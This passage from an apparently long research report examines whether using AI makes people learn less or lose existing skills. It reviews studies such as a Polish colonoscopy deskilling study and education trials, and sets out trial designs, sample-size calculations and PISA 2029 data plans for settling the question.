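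The examinations with AI in the second period strengthen this objection. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% found without AI in the first period. Such systems usually raise detection in trials. If the patients and working conditions had stayed the same, the rate with AI should have been above 28.4%, unless doctors searched so much less carefully that the AI could not make up for it. A change in patients or workload would lower the second-period rates both with and without AI, even if doctors had lost no skill.

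The study gives good reason to worry about deskilling, but it is weak evidence that deskilling occurred. Three months is a short time for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose an ability. A change in attention seems more likely than a loss of knowledge, and it might disappear within days if the AI were permanently removed. Either would be equally bad for patients on a day when the AI system fails.

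Evidence about other experts is mixed. Contractor and Reyes report that Autor and colleagues (2026) found that senior patent lawyers did better work without AI after they had used an AI drafting assistant, while junior lawyers did not. The customer-support workers who handled chats faster during software failures had also gained from using AI. Lawyers and support workers may learn from the AI's suggestions because they read them before accepting them. When AI draws a box around a polyp, the doctor sees where to look but isn't shown how to find the next one.

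### What each study measured

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different outcomes. The table sorts the main results by outcome (SD = standard deviations).

| Outcome | Study | People | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance with the tool | Bastani and colleagues | Turkish high-school students | +48% with a chatbot, +127% with hints |
| Performance with the tool | Strömberg and colleagues | Chinese secondary students | +18% on homework |
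| Learning | Bastani and colleagues | Turkish high-school students | −17% with a chatbot, no difference with hints |
| Learning | Shen and Tamkin | Software developers | 50% on a quiz, against 67% |
| Learning | Contractor and Reyes | American undergraduates | +0.28 SD |
| Learning | Li and colleagues | Students at 19 universities | +0.32 SD |
| Learning | Google and Fab AI | Students in Sierra Leone | +0.26 SD |
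| Learning over months | Strömberg and colleagues | Chinese secondary students | −20% on monthly exams |
| Retention after a week | Contractor and Reyes | American undergraduates | +0.21 SD |
| Retention after 45 days | Barcaui | Brazilian undergraduates | −0.68 SD |
| Loss of an existing skill | Budzyń and colleagues | Polish doctors | 22.4% detection, against 28.4% before |

People nearly always do better while they are using AI. Their learning, when tested without it, ranges from clearly worse to clearly better, depending largely on whether the AI replaced their practice or supported it. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.29. That average includes many tools built for teaching, so it is a poor forecast for a teenager using an ordinary chatbot for an essay due the next day.

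Only the last row concerns skill loss, and it is not a randomised comparison. The trials of learning can't show whether people lose skills they already have, because AI could greatly impair learning even if experienced adults kept all their skills, or the reverse.

Most research on AI in education does not establish cause and effect. *The 50 Percent Problem* cites a Stanford review of more than 800 studies, of which only 20, or at most 2.5%, were causal.

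Pooling weak studies can make their evidence look stronger than it is. One widely shared meta-analysis combined 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT improves learning. Its journal has since retracted it, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*. The publisher cited discrepancies that undermined confidence in the analysis and its conclusions, according to Futurism's *Lesson Unlearned*.

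## What studies would settle whether AI causes lasting skill loss?

No single trial could settle whether AI causes lasting skill loss, because the question covers several possibilities and each needs its own trial. Learners may acquire less skill, or experts may lose skill they already have, and either harm may or may not be reversible. The harm may also begin only above a certain level of use, or affect people who never use AI.

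| Question | Participants | What researchers assign at random |
|---|---|---|
| Do learners acquire less? | Beginners | Practice with AI, practice without it, or no practice |
| Do experts lose skill? | Experienced workers | Starting to use AI or, for current users, stopping |
| Is there a threshold? | Regular users | How much work people delegate, or how good their AI is |
| Does lost skill return? | People whose skill has fallen | Retraining, or ordinary work without AI |
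| Do whole populations change? | Schools or hospitals | When AI arrives, and how many people get it |

### Do learners acquire less?

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for a learning trial, using fact-checking as the example. Participants first judge claims without AI. Researchers then randomly assign them to one of four activities and test them again without AI one or two weeks later. Two groups practise with AI, one seeing its verdict at once and the other only after judging the evidence. A third practises without AI, and a fourth does something unrelated.

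The trial needs two groups without AI, one that practises and one that doesn't. Trattner gives a hypothetical example in which final accuracy is 70% after practice with AI, 70% after ordinary practice and 60% after no practice. The AI users would have learned as much as the people who practised without it. Without the 60% figure, nobody could tell whether both kinds of practice had worked or neither had. If the AI users had scored 65% instead, they would have learned less than they would have from ordinary practice, but they would not have lost any skill.

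Trattner also supposes that people who practised with AI are 20 percentage points more accurate with it than without it. This gap measures how useful the tool is at that moment. A researcher who switched the AI off and saw accuracy drop could easily mistake the drop for skill loss, even though these people may be better without AI than they were at the start.

The last test must use new claims, because people may remember the old ones. If the new claims are harder, an ordinary learner will appear to have got worse. Researchers can avoid this by giving half the participants list A first and list B last, and the other half the reverse.

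One or two weeks is too short a delay for a tool that students use every day. In the Chinese study by Strömberg and colleagues, the full effect on entrance exam scores took about two years to appear, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years*. The study was not randomised, but its result is a good reason to follow students for at least two school years.

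How the AI helps also matters. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, proposes randomly assigning students to one of four AI assistants, which give answers, hints, feedback on the student's attempts, or only an evaluation of those attempts. If all four use the same model, any difference in learning must come from the way they help. But students can click through hints without thinking or carefully check a finished answer, so researchers also need to record whether the student or the AI did the planning, writing and checking. Several companies offer a "learning mode" in their chatbots, but Fan found no public evaluation of whether any of them improves learning.

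The hypothesis that AI makes people learn less would be much weaker if students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did as well on the delayed tests as those who practised alone. A finding of "no significant difference" would not be enough to show this, because a small trial often misses a real loss. Researchers should decide in advance what loss would be too small to matter, and conclude that the groups are equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lies entirely within that margin.

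### How many people would it take?

If researchers assign people individually, each arm of a trial needs about

n = 16/d²

people, where d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, and gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. A loss of 0.15 standard deviations, or about 15 PISA points, requires 16/0.15² = 711 people per arm.

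Schools usually have to assign whole classes, and students in the same class share a teacher and tend to have similar scores. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With m students per class, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many people as one that assigns students individually. For classes of 25 and a ρ of 0.15, this is 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6, so the trial needs about 3,270 people, or 131 classes, per arm.

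| Smallest loss to detect | People per arm, assigned individually | People per arm, in classes of 25 | Classes per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 SD | 100 | 460 | 19 |
| 0.20 SD | 400 | 1,840 | 74 |
| 0.15 SD | 711 | 3,270 | 131 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,600 | 7,360 | 295 |

Testing more students in each group hardly helps. If researchers assigned whole schools and tested 100 students in each, they would still need 113 schools per arm at the same ρ, or 107 with unlimited students per school. Testing students at the start as well helps much more. If the initial scores predict half of the variation in final scores, both within and between classes, researchers need 66 classes per arm instead of 131.

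Some trials have found effects of around 0.4 standard deviations, but Fan recommends planning for 0.1 to 0.2 in studies of everyday use, where people use AI in many ways and researchers measure that use imperfectly. Such studies need thousands of participants.

Many trials are far smaller. *Investigating the Retrieval Effect with and without AI Support* (Davis and Kumar, 2026) describes a registered trial with 141 economics students at Virginia Tech in three groups of 47. Davis and Kumar put the smallest effect they could reliably detect at 0.39 standard deviations. The formula gives 0.58 for groups of that size, but 0.39 is plausible if an earlier test predicts a little over half of the variation in scores. Even then, the trial would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a loss of 0.15 standard deviations.

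Ruling out a loss also takes a large trial. If AI users scored 0.02 standard deviations lower than others in a trial with 711 people in each group, the 90% interval would run from a loss of 0.11 to a gain of 0.07. That would be good evidence against a loss of 0.15, but not against a loss of 0.10.

### Do experts lose what they had?

The cleanest trial would recruit experts before they begin using AI, test them several times without it, and then give AI to a randomly chosen half. Changes in patients or workload could explain the result of the Polish colonoscopy study, but in this trial they would affect both groups.

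To detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the size of the Polish drop, a trial would need about 820 unassisted examinations per arm if the results were independent. But results from the same doctor tend to be similar. If each doctor performs 40 examinations and the intraclass correlation is 0.02, the trial would need about 1,460 examinations by 37 doctors per arm, whereas the Polish study had 19 doctors in total.

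Experts who have never used AI are getting hard to find in some professions, so a randomised withdrawal trial starts with regular users and has half of them work without AI for, say, six months. If AI use has been reducing their unassisted skill, those who stop should improve relative to those who continue. If they get worse, the AI was probably helping them learn or stay in practice.

If the groups stay equal, the result is harder to interpret. The experts may have lost no skill, or they may have lost some that six months of ordinary work did not restore. Records of their performance before they used AI would help distinguish these two cases. The strongest evidence against skill loss would therefore come from the first design, if experts who took up AI stayed within a small, preset margin of the control group on unassisted tests for several years.

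### Is there a threshold?

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to delegate none, half or all of a set of tasks, and full delegation lowers unassisted performance by 0.30 standard deviations. If the harm grows in proportion to the share delegated, delegating half should lower performance by 0.15 standard deviations. If the harm begins only above one half, delegating half should have no effect. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by comparing the middle group with the average of the other two, which requires about 520 people per group. Finding where the threshold lies would require more groups.

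The average could still hide sharp thresholds in individuals. If one person's skill collapses at 30% delegation and another's at 80%, the group's average will decline gradually. Researchers would have to follow the same people as they delegate more and look for sudden drops in each person's skill.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would not test the threshold that Park and colleagues predict, because the collapse in their simulations depends on people choosing how much to delegate. In their equation for skill, with the settings they use in most simulations, people who always delegate 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of tasks end up with a capability of 1.00, 0.80, 0.41 or 0.01, respectively. Capability falls steeply as delegation rises, but without a sudden jump.

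To test that prediction, researchers would have to give groups of people AI of different quality and let them decide how much to use it. The theory predicts that the skills of groups with AI just below and just above the critical quality will diverge widely over time. If skill instead declined steadily as AI quality rose, with no sharp drop, that would count against the theory. Such a trial would be hard to run now because, by Park and colleagues' measure, AI passed the critical quality in 2023. The group below it would need a model worse than GPT-4, and many participants would probably switch to a better one.

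Researchers can also influence how much people delegate to AI without dictating it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* randomly varied the cost of asking AI for help with logic puzzles, which produced different levels of use. A longer trial could do the same with prices or daily limits. Participants would still choose how much to delegate, so losing skill could lead them to delegate more, which could erode their skill further.

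### Does the skill come back?

If a trial finds a skill loss, researchers could extend it by taking AI away from everyone who had it, then randomly assigning half of them to retraining and the other half to ordinary work without AI. They would test both groups after two weeks and after one, three and six months, and compare their scores with those of the people who never had AI. If both groups catch up, ordinary work is enough to recover the skill. If only the retrained group does, the loss is reversible, but ordinary work alone does not reverse it in that time. If neither does, the loss has lasted six months, which is not evidence that it is permanent.

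*The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians* is a partial precedent. Physicians in this trial used language models to work on research projects. After two weeks without the models, 41.2% of those who had succeeded completed a new project unaided. Determining whether their ability had grown or faded would also require an unaided project at the start and a comparison group.

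Studying recovery requires large samples because the effects are fractions of an already small loss. If AI use lowers skill by 0.15 standard deviations and retraining restores half of that, the retrained and non-retrained groups differ by only 0.075. Detecting this difference takes about 2,840 people per group, four times as many as detecting the original loss.

Park and colleagues predict that people whose skill has fallen far enough will hardly recover, even without AI. It would be strong evidence against this if people who had lost most of a skill regained it within a few months. Recovery from a loss of 0.15 standard deviations wouldn't test the prediction, because a loss that small is nowhere near the collapse in the model. No ethics committee would let researchers cause such a collapse in a skill that matters. They could more safely use an invented skill, such as reading a made-up code,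 though people might forget it faster than a skill they had used for 20 years.

### Do people who never use AI change too?

Comparing users with non-users misses any skill loss that both groups share, such as weaker writing if teachers stop setting essays. To detect it, education authorities could introduce an AI tool to schools in random order, for example 40 schools a year for three years, and test every student, whether or not they use it. Hospitals could do the same with a diagnostic system.

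An even better study would give the tool to no students in some schools, half in others and all in the rest. Researchers could then compare students without access in the half-access schools with students in the no-access schools. If the two groups score the same, within a preset margin, that would count against an effect on non-users. If the first group scores lower, something about the school has changed, such as how teachers teach or what students expect of each other.

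Comparisons between schools in the same country would still miss changes that affect every school at once, such as an exam board dropping essays nationwide or publishers shortening their textbooks. Only comparisons between countries, or within one country over time, could detect the effects of such changes.

### What would go wrong, and what could researchers do about it?

Students in the control group can open another chatbot on their phones. Suppose 80% of the AI group and 30% of the control group use AI, a difference of only 50 percentage points. If using AI lowers scores by 0.15 standard deviations, the groups' average scores will differ by only 0.075. If assignment affects scores only by changing AI use, dividing 0.075 by 0.5 recovers the effect on the people whose AI use changed because of their assignment. But the trial still needs four times as many participants as one in which everyone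 follows their assignment. It would be cheaper to supervise practice sessions, or to choose a skill that people can't easily get help with elsewhere.

People may also refuse to work without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in a trial measuring how much AI speeds up software developers. It randomly allowed AI on some of their tasks and banned it on the rest. More developers than in an earlier trial declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed to the refusals. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks on which METR had banned it. METR concluded that its results were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect.

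A withdrawal trial would be just as vulnerable, because the people most attached to AI would be the most likely to refuse. Their skills may also have faded the most, so the trial would tend to underestimate the loss. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks, all of which would suit a study of skill. Another option is to let all participants keep AI but randomly assign half to work without it one day a week. More people would accept this, and it would directly test Park and colleagues' recommendation to spend a fifth of working time without AI.

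Dropout can bias a trial even when equal numbers leave each group. Suppose a fifth of the people without AI leave, and they would have scored 0.5 standard deviations lower than those who stay. The remaining group's average is then 0.1 standard deviations too high, which makes AI look harmful by that amount. Trattner notes that a trial expecting to keep 80% of its participants should recruit 25% more than it needs, or 889 people instead of 711, but this only restores precision and does not reduce the bias. Researchers can reduce the bias by paying people to return for the final test. They can also calculate how badly the missing people would have to score to change the conclusion.

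AI models will also change during a trial that lasts two years. Researchers can keep one version throughout, but the treatment, though clearly defined, will soon be out of date. If they allow updates, a growing loss of skill could come either from longer use or from better models. Enrolling a new group every few months helps separate the two, because at any time people who have used AI for different lengths of time will be using the same model. Trattner recommends saving the model versions, prompts and outputs so that later researchers know what people used.

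People may gain new skills while old ones fade. A programmer may get worse at writing code from memory but better at finding errors in code written by AI, and an average of the two scores could hide both changes. Researchers should measure the two skills separately and ask how often people need the old one. Suppose doctors used to find growths in 28% of patients, and now find them in 30% with AI and 22% when it fails. Patients are still better off on average as long as the AI works more than three-quarters of the time.

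We don't yet know whether ordinary chatbots help or harm learning in the long run, so withholding them for a study isn't clearly unfair. In a dialogue published by To Vima, a Greek newspaper, Schleicher contrasts education with medicine, saying that in education "we put tools out first and then say, 'Let's see what happens.'" Wayne Holmes, a professor at University College London, says in the same dialogue that he has seen no good independent evidence at scale that AI tools are effective or safe in classrooms.

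A common compromise is to give the control group access to the AI later. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), researchers offered the control group a chance to try the AI assistant at the end of the experiment, and 62% were interested. After that point there is no control group, so the trial can't measure effects that take longer to appear. In trials with doctors, patient safety matters more than fairness to the control group. Doctors could be tested on recorded examinations instead of live patients, though this would test only whether they notice a growth, not how well they steer the camera.

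### Which trials are under way?

Several registered trials measure what people can do after AI is taken away, but they mostly concern learning or memory. Lippens and Van der Linden (2026), in *The impact of generative AI on productivity in knowledge work*, plan to end their experiment with a memory task, when participants no longer have AI. Keskar et al. (2026), in *From Autopilot to Co-Pilot*, will teach students to write prompts that complement their own effort, and will use a closed-book exam as one outcome. The results will help show whether training can prevent a failure to learn.

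*AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, by Bloom and Moore (2026), is the registered trial that comes closest to testing experienced workers. A large technology firm randomly gave some of its thousands of sales and support employees a set of AI tools, including an assistant that listens to calls and makes suggestions. The outcomes include "subsequent learning", which would be evidence about skill loss only if the firm measured how employees performed without the tools. The firm has since given the tools to everyone, which ended the comparison. Bloom and Moore registered the study in May 2026, after the randomised phase and after the firm had analysed some of the sales results, so registration protects less than usual against choosing favourable analyses.

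### What could better national data add?

Trials estimate AI's effect on participants, but to predict its effect on a country's scores, researchers also need to know how people there use it. Suppose trials find that students who delegate their schoolwork to AI lose 20 PISA points and students who ask it for explanations gain 10. In one country, 10% of students delegate and 40% ask for explanations, so the average should rise by 2 points. In another, the shares are reversed, so the average should fall by 7. Half of the students use AI in each country, so a survey that measures only whether students use it would miss the difference.

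Usage logs could provide that information more accurately than students' memories. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* drew on millions of logged interactions on a mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. General chatbots are harder to study because their logs contain no test scores. Fan cites an analysis of 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's chatbot. Nearly half were direct requests with minimal engagement, but the logs don't show what those students learned.

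Fan proposes linking logs of students' AI conversations, with their consent, to tests taken without AI. Software would have to classify the conversations, and Fan's trial run shows why people must check the results. Two people sorted descriptions of work tasks by the type of thinking involved, and their agreement score was 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When a shortcut sorted the descriptions by their first verb, its agreement with people was only 0.49. Fan also wants teachers who assign grades to have no control over the data, and students to be able to refuse without penalty. If many heavy users refuse, the logs will have the same selection problem as METR's trial.

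A country could also retest some of its PISA students two years later, using equivalent questions and no AI. With logs of the students' AI use, researchers could see whether those who delegated more work to AI had fallen behind others with the same first score. This would not prove that AI caused the difference, but it would be much better evidence than a comparison of two national averages.

The next PISA round could provide some of this evidence. In 2029, the OECD will make reading the main subject and add a test of media and AI literacy. The field trial is due in 2028, according to The Educator's *World's biggest education test to assess students on AI literacy*. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of the new test's framework, describes tasks in which students search a simulated internet to check a news story and may use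 a simulated AI tool to create a post about it. Countries could compare an old skill, reading, with a new one, but there will be no earlier AI literacy scores from which to calculate a trend.

The plans are weaker on how students use AI in everyday schoolwork. The OECD's *PISA 2029 International Options* (2025) offers countries four options, but none is a questionnaire about students' use of technology. A new questionnaire on emerging policy issues covers six topics, including cyberbullying and absenteeism, but not AI use. The teacher questionnaire will ask about AI in language lessons, but the OECD can link teachers' answers to schools but not to individual students. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues suggest asking about attitudes to AI and "digital dependence", which would rely on self-report. The main student questionnaire could still include better questions about chatbots.

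The simulated tools would also allow an experiment within PISA. The OECD could give students the same task, randomly assign half of them an AI assistant, and compare the two groups' results. This would measure how much AI helps students in each country during the task. As in Trattner's example, a large benefit would not mean that students had lost any skill.

Researchers should also register their predictions before students take the 2029 test. They could use trial results and usage data to predict a range for each country's change in reading scores. If delegation could cause a loss of anywhere from 5 to 35 points, the predicted fall for the country where 40% delegate is 1 to 13 points. Too few countries take part to test clearly whether scores fall more where delegation is more common. But if the average in the country with 40% delegation fell by 30 points, students' own delegation would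 explain less than half of the decline, even at the top of the predicted range.

Comparing declines across tasks would be a sharper test. If delegation to chatbots is the cause, reading scores should fall more on tasks that students often delegate, such as summarising a long text, than on tasks they usually do themselves. An equal or smaller decline on the often-delegated tasks would count against that explanation, provided the researchers classified the tasks before seeing the scores.
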